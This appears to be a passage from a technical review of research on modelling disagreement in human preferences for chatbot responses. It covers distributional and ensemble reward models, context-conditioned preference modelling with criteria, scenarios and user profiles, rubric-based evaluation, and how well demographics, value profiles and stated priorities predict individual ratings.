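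Zhang and colleagues used their classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench. They applied it to responses from the five highest-ranked language models and averaged the five divisiveness scores for each prompt. Of the 50 prompts, 21 (42%) involved a split between complying and refusing, and eight (16%) were underspecified.

The filter evidently finds some prompts that a benchmark's creators would want to examine. But the researchers identified these splits by reading the prompts and responses, not by collecting new votes. They also did not report how common such splits are in the rest of WildBench, so it is hard to say how much better the filter is than picking prompts at random. A developer could still use it to decide which prompts to show to more annotators, which would be cheaper than collecting several votes on every prompt.

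### Opinions that form separate groups

A normal distribution has only one peak. If half of annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A normal distribution with these values puts 38% of opinions between 2 and 4, where there are none. A classifier over five ratings avoids this problem because it can give high probabilities to 1 and 5 and low ones to 2, 3 and 4.

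*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposed a model that can predict any shape of distribution on a continuous scale. It uses diffusion, a technique behind many image generators. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents their content. A small neural network then starts from random noise and, guided by those numbers, removes the noise in steps until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which may cluster around several values.

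The researchers first checked whether human ratings have this pattern. In the version of HelpSteer2 that includes every annotator's rating, 43% of responses had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart. In 28% the ratings formed separate clusters, and in 24% they included both low and high values. But with only three to five ratings per response, gaps can appear by chance even if opinions in the wider population form one broad peak.

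They then measured how far, on average, the model's predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every response, so the model had learned something about individual responses. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure, at 0.85 compared with 1.02, but slightly worse on two others. The comparison did not include a mean-and-variance model or a classifier over five ratings, so it does not show that diffusion is better than those simpler methods.

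The model predicted separate peaks more often when people disagreed. It did so for 63% of responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of those whose ratings were at most one point apart. Because the second figure is so high, the model can't yet reliably detect disagreement.

Wang and colleagues also used the predicted distributions to decide when the model should abstain. On one benchmark, where the model chose the more helpful of two responses, accuracy rose from 81% to 88% when it skipped the 30% of pairs whose predicted distributions overlapped most. Some of this improvement probably comes from skipping pairs with similar average scores, which a single-score model could also do. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's average score improved results by less than 0.4 percentage points.

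### Several reward models that vote

AUROC measures whether a model ranks divided pairs above agreed ones, but a model can rank pairs well and still estimate the vote split poorly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore measures ranking and vote estimates separately. Suppose people split 60–40 on one item and 90–10 on another, and a model predicts 95–5 and 99–1. The model correctly identifies the more divisive item but greatly underestimates the disagreement on both.

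*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a weighted ensemble of reward models to match the vote shares directly. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the models that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. For instance, if 60% of annotators prefer A, models with 60% of the weight should score A higher.

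They measure the error as the squared difference between the two shares. A single deterministic model always puts 100% of the weight on one response, so when a share p of annotators prefer A, its error cannot be lower than

min{p², (1 − p)²}

When people split 60–40 between two responses, a single model that can predict only 0 or 1 does best by predicting 1 for the majority's choice, which gives a squared error of (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Three such models, weighted equally and split two to one, would average about 0.67, for an error of about 0.004.

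Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even when the vote shares are known exactly. But Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can come close, because the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1 divided by the permitted error. They train the models one at a time, each on the errors of those before it. If the first model prefers A on the 60–40 pair, it overstates A's support by 40 percentage points, so training pushes the second towards B. Weighting the two models 0.6 and 0.4 would then match the vote on this pair. The same weights apply to every pair, so the match is usually only approximate.

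The researchers built ensembles of up to eight models for each of four datasets. Three of the datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain human votes, and the fourth uses scores from other reward models. On unseen prompts, two to four models were enough to get a lower error than any single deterministic model could, and the improvement levelled off at about six models.

This is an easy test to pass, because it counts a single model's preference as all or nothing. A Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares can predict 60% for the pair above and have no error. An ensemble's real advantage is that each member ranks responses consistently and can be used to train a separate language model. Developers could then show users several answers, let them choose the model they like, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight.

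The number of votes also limits how precisely anyone can measure success. If the true division is 60–40 and only four people vote, the observed share will differ from 60% by chance, which adds an average of 0.06 to the measured error, even for a perfect ensemble.

### Learning from simulated votes

Collecting many human votes on each pair is expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained automated judges to state the probability that people would prefer response B. They fine-tuned two small language models in two ways, each using 50,000 labels. In one version, the model learned to reproduce vote shares on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. In the other, it learned by reinforcement from 50,000 prompts with one label each, receiving the reward

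1 − (p − y)²

where p is the probability it stated and y is 1 if the label favoured B and 0 otherwise.

This reward encourages the judge to predict the true share. Suppose 70% of people prefer B. A judge that always predicts 100% gets an average reward of 0.70, while one that predicts 70% gets 0.79, the highest possible average. Each pair has only one label, so no single pair shows that people disagree, but the judge learns the right level of confidence from many similar pairs.

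Reinforcement on more prompts worked better than fine-tuning on fewer prompts with more labels each. For the model based on Google's Gemma 2, the mean squared error in the predicted vote share was 0.076 with reinforcement and 0.097 with fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which adjusts an existing judge's confidence with a single number, achieved 0.084 without further training. Even the best result corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points, so the judge could easily mistake an even split for a clear majority.

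The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to answer as a series of randomly chosen personas. The results therefore show that a judge can learn to predict another model's simulated disagreement. On human data, the Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test used only majority labels, so it did not measure how well the judge predicts human vote shares.

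Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used simulated votes for a smaller change to standard training. Their model still gives each response a single score, but they ask for a wider gap when people are likely to agree. The language model Llama 3 70B votes ten times on each pair, and these votes determine a margin:

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

The margin m is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for eight votes to two, and 0 for an even split. The loss becomes log(1 + e^(−(d − m))), where d is the winner's lead in score, so a unanimous pair needs a lead one point larger than an evenly split pair to reach the same loss. However, even for an evenly split pair, the loss keeps falling as the recorded winner's lead grows, so the margin never trains the model to narrow that lead.

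The test used 150 pairs of responses. For each pair, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the 106 prompts with several good answers, and stayed at 0.80 for the 44 prompts with one correct answer. One would hope for an improvement on prompts with several good answers, but this one is small for a test of this size. The annotators were also estimating the votes of imaginary people, and real people may vote differently.

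### Who prefers what, and why

A predicted spread does not show which people prefer which response. Suppose people divide evenly between a short and a long answer to one prompt, and between a formal and a casual answer to another. The people who prefer the short answer might also prefer the formal one, or they might prefer the casual one. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so two very different ensembles could match them perfectly. Halpern and colleagues accept that they cannot recover the true mixture of preferences from anonymous votes. They aim only for an ensemble that reproduces the vote shares, so its members need not correspond to any real group.

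The spread also does not show why people disagree. A model trained on one round of votes cannot distinguish response noise from persistent disagreement, or different tastes from different readings of the question. It may also predict disagreement where there is none. Suppose annotators all give correct answers a 5 and wrong answers a 1, but the reward model cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If half of a set of similar-looking answers are wrong, its best prediction for each answer is an even split between 1s and 5s, although the annotators agree on every answer.

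How developers should use a spread depends on its cause. Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate helped Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid answers that were helpful but harmful. In the chatbot for university applicants, the same rule could count against information about the Pell Grant, because it is valuable to some students and irrelevant to most. The two predicted distributions might look alike, but the developer would want to withhold the harmful answer from everyone and give the Pell Grant information to the students who need it.

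## How much does stating the purpose or criteria settle a comparison?

A distributional reward model may learn that readers disagree about which of two explanations of Schrödinger's cat is better, but it cannot tell which one a particular reader would prefer. A line about who is asking, or why, might make the choice easy. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) therefore propose judging responses in two steps in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. A person or a model first specifies the context, and the reward model then scores each response given that context.

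The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Most judgements of chatbot responses are not basic, because context the judge can't see could reverse them. For example, the better of two answers to an etiquette question may depend on where the reader lives.

Separate scores for each context would also let developers decide how to combine them, instead of accepting the Borda count by default. For example, they could weight each score by how common its context is. The scores would still not measure how much each group gains from a response, because they come from choices alone.

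### Two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong such a model can be. For each context z, let p(z) be its true probability given the prompt, and let Δ(z) be how much better A is than B in that context. The overall gap is the weighted average

Δ = Σ p(z) × Δ(z)

The model has its own estimates of both quantities. Calling them q(z) and D(z), its overall gap is

D = Σ q(z) × D(z)

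To find the error, subtract D from Δ, then add and subtract Σ p(z) × D(z). Rearranging gives

Δ − D = Σ p(z) × [Δ(z) − D(z)] + Σ D(z) × [p(z) − q(z)]

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − D| ≤ Σ p(z) × |Δ(z) − D(z)| + Σ |D(z)| × |p(z) − q(z)|

The first sum is the prediction error, which comes from misjudging the responses even when the context is known. The second is the context error, which comes from being wrong about who is asking or why.

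Suppose 70% of the people who send a prompt are experts, who favour A by 2, and 30% are beginners, who favour B by 3. The model assumes an even mixture and underestimates the experts' preference. In the table, a positive gap means A is preferred.

| | Experts | Beginners | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 70% | 30% | |
| True gap | +2 | −3 | +0.5 |
| Model's assumed share | 50% | 50% | |
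| Model's gap | +1.5 | −3 | −0.75 |

The true overall gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3, or 0.5, so A is better on average. The model calculates 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.75, and ranks B first. Its error of 1.25 has two parts:

- The prediction error is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, because the model is wrong by 0.5 about the experts and right about the beginners.
- The context error is 1.5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.90, because each group's share is wrong by 20 percentage points.

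Correcting only the experts' gap would leave the model at −0.5, still favouring B, but correcting only the shares would move it to +0.15 and give the right ranking.

The two parts add up to exactly 1.25 because both mistakes push the model towards B. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the bound is larger than the actual error. If the model had estimated the experts' gap as 2.5 instead of 1.5, its actual error would be 0.75 and the bound would be 1.45.

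If the reader is known to be an expert, the model doesn't need to average the preferences of experts and beginners, and its only error is the 0.5 by which it underestimates the experts' preference. But if it misclassifies the expert as a beginner, it uses a gap of −3 when the true gap is +2. The error is then 5, of which 4.5 comes from the misclassification.

A more specific context makes the preference easier to predict, but the context itself is harder to guess. At the extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is A". Prediction would then be trivial, but whoever supplied the context would already have had to work out which response is preferred. Pitis and colleagues suspect that the trade-off between the two difficulties is smooth. Specifying the context first and then predicting the preference is most useful when a single statement, such as a description of the reader, applies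 to many comparisons.

### A pizza essay with two purposes

The proposal depends on whether reward models can use a stated context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built Reasonable Preference Reversal, a dataset in which the context alone determines which response is preferred. Every pair of responses comes with two contexts, and each context favours a different response.

In one example, a user asks for a five-paragraph essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A covers nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, while response B covers sales and supply chains. A should win if the criterion is "Incorporates verified nutritional facts and historical data about pineapple and pizza", but B should win if it is the economic impact on the food industry.

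A second version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a short scenario that implies it. For the pizza essay, one scenario describes a student doing a project for a nutrition class, and the other a student preparing for a business competition.

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, wrote the criteria, scenarios and responses. It also rejected examples in which the context did not clearly favour one response. Of about 42,000 initial prompts, 11,167 remained, and the researchers kept 1,000 of these for testing.

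Without context, every model chose the right response about half the time, as expected when the right response depends on missing information. The table shows how often they were right with the context.

| Judge | Stated criterion | Described scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after fine-tuning on the dataset | 98.5% | 96.2% |
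| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People | 97.0% | 95.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo was noticeably worse with scenarios, where it had to infer what the reader would value. The fine-tuned model improved most on these, presumably because its training data included thousands of similar scenarios.

The fine-tuned model's lead over people is smaller than the margin of error, because the people, who were the researchers themselves, judged 100 examples of each kind. The data are also synthetic, and the researchers accept that their filtering made the preferences rather easy to judge once the context was known. The result shows that a small reward model can learn to apply a criterion that clearly separates two responses, but not how often a criterion would separate the responses that real annotators disagree about.

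The training did carry over to a dataset that another group built from varied system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. On that dataset, the Mistral model's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7% after fine-tuning, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well follow criteria more closely.

### Instructions that models ignored

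A model can appear to use the context when the context only agrees with what it would have chosen without it. Pitis and colleagues therefore took two datasets of ordinary comparisons and added criteria that should completely change the model's behaviour.

One criterion described a game of nonsense in which ratings should be random and unrelated to the response. A model that followed it would match the original labels half the time. On Preference Bench, a set of comparisons, the untuned Mistral model still matched them 81% of the time, and Prometheus 2, a model designed to apply written criteria, did so 88% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo matched them 49% of the time and the fine-tuned Mistral model 54%.

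The other criterion was a request for bad examples, with higher ratings for poor responses. A model that followed it would pick the response originally labelled as worse. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct picked the originally preferred response in 87% of the Preference Bench comparisons, about as often as with no added criterion.

Fine-tuning helped less with the instruction to prefer bad answers when the choices came from real users. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two language models, the fine-tuned Mistral model agreed with users 77% of the time without context and 52% with the instruction. Reversing every choice would have lowered agreement to 23%. GPT-4 Turbo came closer to a full reversal, as its agreement with users fell from 72% to 39%.

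Few users want nonsense or bad answers, but the same weakness would matter for a reader who wants something unusual. If a model gives more weight to general quality than to the stated context, the context will have the least effect for people whose preferences differ most from the average.

### One profile for many prompts

Pitis and colleagues also tested user context, because a description of the user might apply across prompts, whereas a criterion written for a pizza essay doesn't help with an unrelated prompt. They wrote five user profiles with the help of GPT-4 Turbo. One user wants precise, practical answers without personal anecdotes, while another likes stories and poetic language. GPT-4 Turbo then took the role of each user and chose between the responses in each of the 1,000 test examples.

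The fine-tuned Mistral model matched these choices 53% of the time on average without a profile and 80% with the full profile. Another test replaced the full profile with one that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from a sample of the user's choices.

| Profile given to the model | Agreement with the simulated user |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Inferred from 2 choices | 64% |
| Inferred from 8 choices | 70% |
| Inferred from 32 choices | 76% |
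| The true profile | 80% |

Thirty-two choices recovered about 85% of the benefit of the true profile, on average, but the results varied widely between users. For the user who liked imaginative but straightforward explanations, accuracy rose from 31% without a profile to 76% with 32 choices. The user who wanted practical, inclusive and affordable solutions was harder to predict, with accuracy of 53% without a profile, 61% with 32 choices and only 67% with the true profile.

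Several design choices make a large effect more likely. The researchers started with 20 profiles, dropped four for which GPT-4's choices depended too much on the order of the responses, and picked five that differed clearly. A random group of people might be more alike, which would leave less disagreement for a profile to explain. The response pairs were also designed to appeal to different tastes. And GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profiles, simulated the users and inferred the profiles from their choices, so the model's associations between personality and taste affected every step.

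The results fit the suspected trade-off. The fine-tuned model was right 98.5% of the time with a criterion written for one comparison, 96.2% with a scenario, and 80.3% with a profile used for every prompt.

### Guessed context and context written afterwards

For data from real users, the researchers returned to Chatbot Arena and selected 1,000 comparisons. Nobody had recorded why the users asked their questions, so GPT-4 wrote a likely criterion for each comparison in two ways.

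In one version, GPT-4 saw the prompt and both responses, decided which response it preferred, and wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same decision. Adding these guessed criteria raised the fine-tuned model's agreement with users from 77.2% to 78.1%, a difference of nine comparisons out of 1,000 that could easily be chance.

In the other version, GPT-4 was also given the user's chosen response and wrote the criterion the user had probably applied. With these criteria, agreement reached 90.9%.

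Only the version without the users' choices resembles a real prediction. Its gain was probably small because the guessed criterion mainly reflects GPT-4's own judgement. Without context, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with users only 72.0% of the time, less often than the fine-tuned model did. Some models that started with lower accuracy gained more. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with users rose to 77.1% when it scored responses against the criteria.

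A criterion written after the choice can reveal which response the user chose. Suppose the user chose the only response with a worked example, but for some other reason. The criterion "Includes a worked example" would still identify that response. The instructions to GPT-4 ruled out superficial criteria such as length but could not prevent this. The 90.9% therefore shows that a sentence can describe a plausible reason for most choices and that the model can apply it. To find out how much a stated purpose helps, researchers would need to ask users for it before showing them the responses.

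Pitis and colleagues came closer to this on two other datasets by writing one context for each category of prompt, which a developer could do in advance. For programming questions, for example, they wrote that the response "includes correctly working code that is free of bugs". Adding these contexts raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 83.8% to 87.1% on RewardBench, and from 88.7% to 91.9% on a small set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

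### Do people agree more when they know the purpose?

The experiments described so far measured whether models could match a label. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding context makes evaluators agree more with one another.

The study began with 3,580 requests from five collections used to test language models. GPT-4o classified 76% of them as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some requests in more than one class. Three language models all labelled 1,881 of the requests as needing more context, and these became the test set.

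The context took the form of follow-up questions with answers, as if the chatbot had asked them before replying. If a user asked "Is coffee good for you?", the chatbot might ask whether they have hypertension. If they said yes, a list of coffee's benefits would be a poor response. Each request had about nine such questions. Language models generated the questions and answers, but people who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic.

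People then compared responses from three pairs of language models on 100 requests per pair. Three evaluators judged each comparison, and agreement is the share who gave the most common verdict.

| Who saw the context | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.7% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Only the evaluators | 75.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
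| The evaluators and the models | 76.0% | 74.7% | 74.3% |

Agreement was higher than in the first row in all six comparisons, but only the largest increase, from 66.0% to 74.7%, was statistically significant. Even with context, people disagreed a great deal. Three people choosing at random between A, B and a tie would average 63% on this measure.

The middle row gives the cleanest comparison because the responses stayed the same. When the models were also given the context, they wrote new responses, which may have been easier to tell apart. In both settings, evaluators who saw the context had to check whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer before giving an overall preference. Some of the extra agreement may come from working through the same checklist rather than from knowing who was asking.

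Automated judges also became more consistent, with agreement rising by 8 to 11 percentage points when they saw the context and the responses stayed the same. These increases were all statistically significant, partly because the judges evaluated all 1,881 requests rather than 100.

Context also changed which model the automated judges preferred. Without it, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%, but when given the context and the same responses, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%. People preferred Gemini both times, by 49% to 40% without context and by 51% to 41% with it, although each of these leads amounts to fewer than ten requests. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the automated judges may have relied more heavily on counting how many of the stated requirements each response met.

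When the models had also seen the context, both people and judges preferred GPT-4o, people by 53% to 33% and judges by 68% to 32%. This shift means something different, because GPT-4o apparently used the context better in its new responses. A ranking based on bare prompts would not have shown that ability.

Evaluators also explained their choices in writing. When they were given context, the share of explanations based on style, tone, length and similar features fell by five to seven percentage points. People may rely on such features when they don't know what the user needs, which could help explain the earlier finding that verbosity and format are prominent in contested pairs. But the researchers counted following the context as content, so adding any context was likely to shift some explanations away from style.

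A request without context still gets a response that suits some people better than others. Malaviya and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how relevant GPT-4o's default responses would be to different kinds of reader. The responses seemed to best suit Western readers, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. The evidence for this is limited, because the correlation between Gemini's ratings and people's across individual requests was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income.

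The study shows that evaluators agree somewhat more when asked to imagine the same user. Because the contexts were invented, it cannot establish what the original users wanted.

### Criteria written for annotators

Developers can also give annotators written criteria while they collect preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this for a series of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. For each pair, language models wrote a description that included the qualities of a good response and a guideline for choosing between the two responses. People who checked 500 of these descriptions rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average.

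In one experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The researchers trained a reward model on each set and averaged each model's scores across several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new annotations (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the written descriptions | 72.1 |
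| The full procedure, including search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Descriptions telling annotators what to value added 0.7 points, barely more than the difference of up to 0.6 between the three sets before the experiment. Tools for checking whether a response was right added another 2.1 points, which was most of the improvement.

A second comparison gave a similar result. The researchers relabelled pairs that people had already verified and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones. On objective pairs, people working without language models matched 81% of the old labels, and a combination of people and language models matched 87%. On subjective pairs, the figures were 76% and 77%.

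Liu, Zeng and colleagues also mention early experiments with preference specifications, which state in advance what a preference is based on. When they mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences, the reward models tended to learn irrelevant patterns such as text formatting. Specifications helped them avoid such conflicts and improved language models' labels. This is consistent with the two-step proposal, but the researchers give no figures and describe the findings as under-studied.

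In the main procedure, each pair has one guideline and one correct label, whereas each pair in the pizza dataset has two contexts and either response can win. Annotators who follow the same guideline will agree more often even if their own preferences differ as much as before, because whoever wrote the guideline has already decided which preference counts. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences. They also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators could not decide.

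### Criteria written before the responses exist

The criteria written for Chatbot Arena could reveal the winner because GPT-4 had seen the responses. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, avoid this by writing the criteria from the prompt alone. Their method uses no human preference labels. It combines three scores, each between 0 and 1:

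- For the rubric score, GPT-5 writes a weighted list of criteria for the prompt. Another language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no.
- For the overall score, a language model rates the whole response out of 10 without seeing the rubric, and the result is divided by 10.
- For the code score, small programs check requirements such as a word limit, and the score is the share of checks that the response passes.

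Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a response meets the first, partly meets the second and fails the third. Its rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 0.67. If it also gets 8 out of 10 overall and passes one of two code checks, its reward is the average of 0.67, 0.8 and 0.5, which is about 0.66. For prompts without checkable requirements, the reward is the average of only the first two scores.

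On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the rubric alone scored 77.0 and the overall rating alone scored 80.0. Together they scored 84.7, and adding the code checks raised this to 85.1. Every version used the same language model to judge the responses.

Written criteria were thus worse than a general impression when used alone, but helped when combined with it. Weng and colleagues argue that judging criteria one at a time can miss how the parts of a response work together, while an overall rating can overlook specific requirements. Part of the gain may also come from averaging two imperfect judgements, which usually reduces error.

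The researchers also used the combined reward to train a small language model. Its average score on two instruction-following tests and one writing test rose from 40.3 to 49.9, compared with 44.2 with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the reward. This is encouraging for tasks with explicit requirements, which the code checks are designed for.

These benchmarks assume that some responses are better for everyone, so they do not test whether a rubric resolves disagreement. A rubric written from the prompt alone can't include information that the prompt leaves out. For the question about Schrödinger's cat, GPT-5 would have to assume a particular reader, or write criteria so general that both explanations meet them. Developers can read the assumption in a rubric and change it, which is an advantage over a standard reward model.

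### Do people agree on what the criteria mean?

No published study seems to have compared the same people's judgements of the same pairs of chatbot responses before and after they read the criteria, but several from 2026 examine parts of the question.

*RubricBench* (2026) found that accuracy depended heavily on who wrote the criteria. People chose the correct response in 92.0% of comparisons with rubrics written by people, but in only 61.0% with rubrics generated by Google's Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83.0% to 54.0%, not far from guessing. Apparently, people had little trouble applying good criteria, but poor criteria misled them or failed to separate the responses. The experiment compared two kinds of rubric, so it does not show how well people would have done without one. It also measured accuracy against a correct label, not agreement between people who want different things.

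Experts can disagree even about long, factual documents when they choose freely. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports written by AI systems. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

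The researchers trained a model to write criteria for each question from these preferences, and the criteria picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time. The researchers describe the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit and attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But a model can match experts' preferences more often than two experts agree with each other. If 80% of experts prefer A, two of them will agree 68% of the time, while a model that picks A will match 80% of them. The criteria may therefore be missing something that most experts share.

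*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) examined why people disagree when they apply the same criteria. Two annotators used rubrics based on the views of people who know the objects well. Their agreement varied widely between objects and was particularly low for the guide cane, which blind people use to detect obstacles.

In discussions afterwards, the annotators traced many of their disagreements to unclear wording, some of which a simple edit could fix. Other criteria lacked enough detail to rule out different interpretations. Members of the communities had relied on concrete visual details that the written rubric left out. The study concerned images, but the same thing could happen with text. People given a criterion such as "appropriate for a beginner" may still disagree about which response meets it.

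Agreement among judges is not enough to show that rewriting a vague criterion has improved it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a language model to break rubrics into 75 smaller criteria, then clarified those on which automated judges disagreed most. After the changes, the judges agreed more often with one another but no more often with people. A clearer rule can lead judges to the same verdict even if it isn't the rule people had in mind.

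## Which facts about a person predict what that person prefers?

When people disagree because they want different things, clearer criteria won't resolve the disagreement, so a reward model needs context about the user. This could be the person's age or country, priorities stated in a survey, past choices, or facts a chatbot has stored about them. Pitis and colleagues raised accuracy from 53% to 80% by adding a user profile, but their users were simulated. The gains have been much smaller with real people.

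A person's past judgements have improved predictions more reliably than anything else researchers have tested, especially when the person explained them. Demographics have seldom helped except on political questions. A model that knows only the average preference will already predict many of a person's choices, because most people prefer, for example, a relevant answer to a refusal. A fact about the person helps only if it corrects some of the remaining errors.

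### Measuring what a fact is worth

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) measures how well a language model predicts a person's ratings when given different kinds of information about that person. The model received no information, the rater's demographics, examples of their past ratings, or a value profile, which is a text describing the values that seem to underlie those ratings. A separate language model wrote the profiles. The researchers fine-tuned the predicting model and tested it on people who were not in its training data.

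For example, one question was whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. The model gave "moral" a 92% probability for a profile that included "Strong belief in individual liberty and autonomy", and "immoral" a 94% probability for one that included "Prioritization of collective good over individual needs".

The researchers measured each kind of information by how much it reduced the model's loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating:

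usable information = average loss without the information − average loss with it

Suppose people answer yes or no, and each answer is equally common. A model with no information about them gives each answer 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If past ratings let it predict with 80% confidence and be right 80% of the time, its average loss falls to 0.50, so the ratings provide 0.19 of usable information. If a profile written from those ratings gives 76% confidence and accuracy instead, the loss is 0.55 and the usable information is 0.14, about 74% of what the ratings provided.

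Overconfidence raises the model's loss. If the model were right 80% of the time but always 99% confident, its average loss would be 0.93, which is worse than if it always gave each of the two options a 50% chance.

Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information in each of the four largest datasets, which cover American public opinion, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgements. This is impressive for a summary that a person could read and correct, but the gain from that information was small to begin with. In the dataset of moral judgements, each "rater" was a value, right or duty rather than a person. PRISM, the only one of the six datasets in which people chose between chatbot responses, had only 8,000 ratings after processing, which made its results noisy.

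A profile is also a guess. Sorensen and colleagues point out that several values could explain the same ratings, so the choice between them may be arbitrary.

### Demographics

Five of the six datasets included demographics, and in four of those five, value profiles contained more usable information. The exception was the survey of American opinion, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. In the other four, demographics improved predictions only slightly, and usually not by a statistically significant amount, even when the model was given all of a person's recorded characteristics. Combining demographics with a profile generally gave the best predictions, so the two do not contain exactly the same information.

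The researchers also sorted raters into a few groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. In the opinion survey, one group was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the model that wrote the profiles had no information about anyone's politics. In the data on toxic conversations, the groups did not match any demographic category, and two people of the same age, sex and country could easily be in different groups. Raters there differed mainly in how sensitive they were to offensive language, and dividing them into two groups kept 60% of the usable information.

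Demographics were even less useful for predicting choices in PRISM. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) first tested a model that used only the responses, and it correctly ordered 65.8% of the pairs left out of its training. Adding participants' demographics and experience with AI lowered this by 0.55 percentage points. Extra information can reduce accuracy because a model trained on about 1,300 people can learn accidental patterns that do not hold for anyone else.

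These results fit the finding by Zhang, Milli and colleagues that the values people preferred in everyday responses were distributed similarly in five countries. Demographics may still be worth collecting to check whether a reward model serves some groups worse than others.

### What people say matters and what they reward

Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated from 0 to 100 how important several qualities were in a chatbot's responses. Chen and colleagues compared seven of these stated priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants later gave to 29,347 responses.

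Almost everyone rated helpfulness (average 90), factual accuracy (89) and good writing (87) as important. Participants differed more on whether responses should reflect their own values (average 54). Ratings that are high for nearly everyone reveal little about how people differ, so the analysis mainly used each person's relative priorities.

They then compared responses to the same prompt to see which features predicted higher scores. Like Kirk and colleagues, they found that longer responses and lists scored higher, and refusals scored lower. Length mattered most. Responses that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, while those one standard deviation more similar to the prompt, a rough measure of relevance, scored 3.7 points higher. Cautions and caveats made almost no difference. The survey had not asked about length, layout or refusals.

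Whether people rewarded the qualities they had prioritised depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. The researchers first used simple text features, such as counting cautionary phrases to measure safety. On average, a higher priority for a quality added only 0.09 points to the reward for the matching feature, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The features partly explain this result. The feature for factual accuracy was a count of numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relation to how factual participants found a response. They found longer responses more factual, so someone who wanted accuracy might have favoured longer responses, whatever their count.

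The researchers then measured each quality by what other participants thought of the model that wrote the response. This time, stated priorities did predict scores. For instance, people who cared more about creativity tended to give higher scores to models that others found creative. The effect averaged 0.93 points across the seven qualities, compared with −0.06 when the researchers mismatched priorities and qualities. Stated priorities therefore provide real information about what people like, but not much about which features of a text will please them.

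Even so, they did not improve predictions of which response a person would prefer. The table shows how adding each kind of information changed the accuracy of the model that started at 65.8%.

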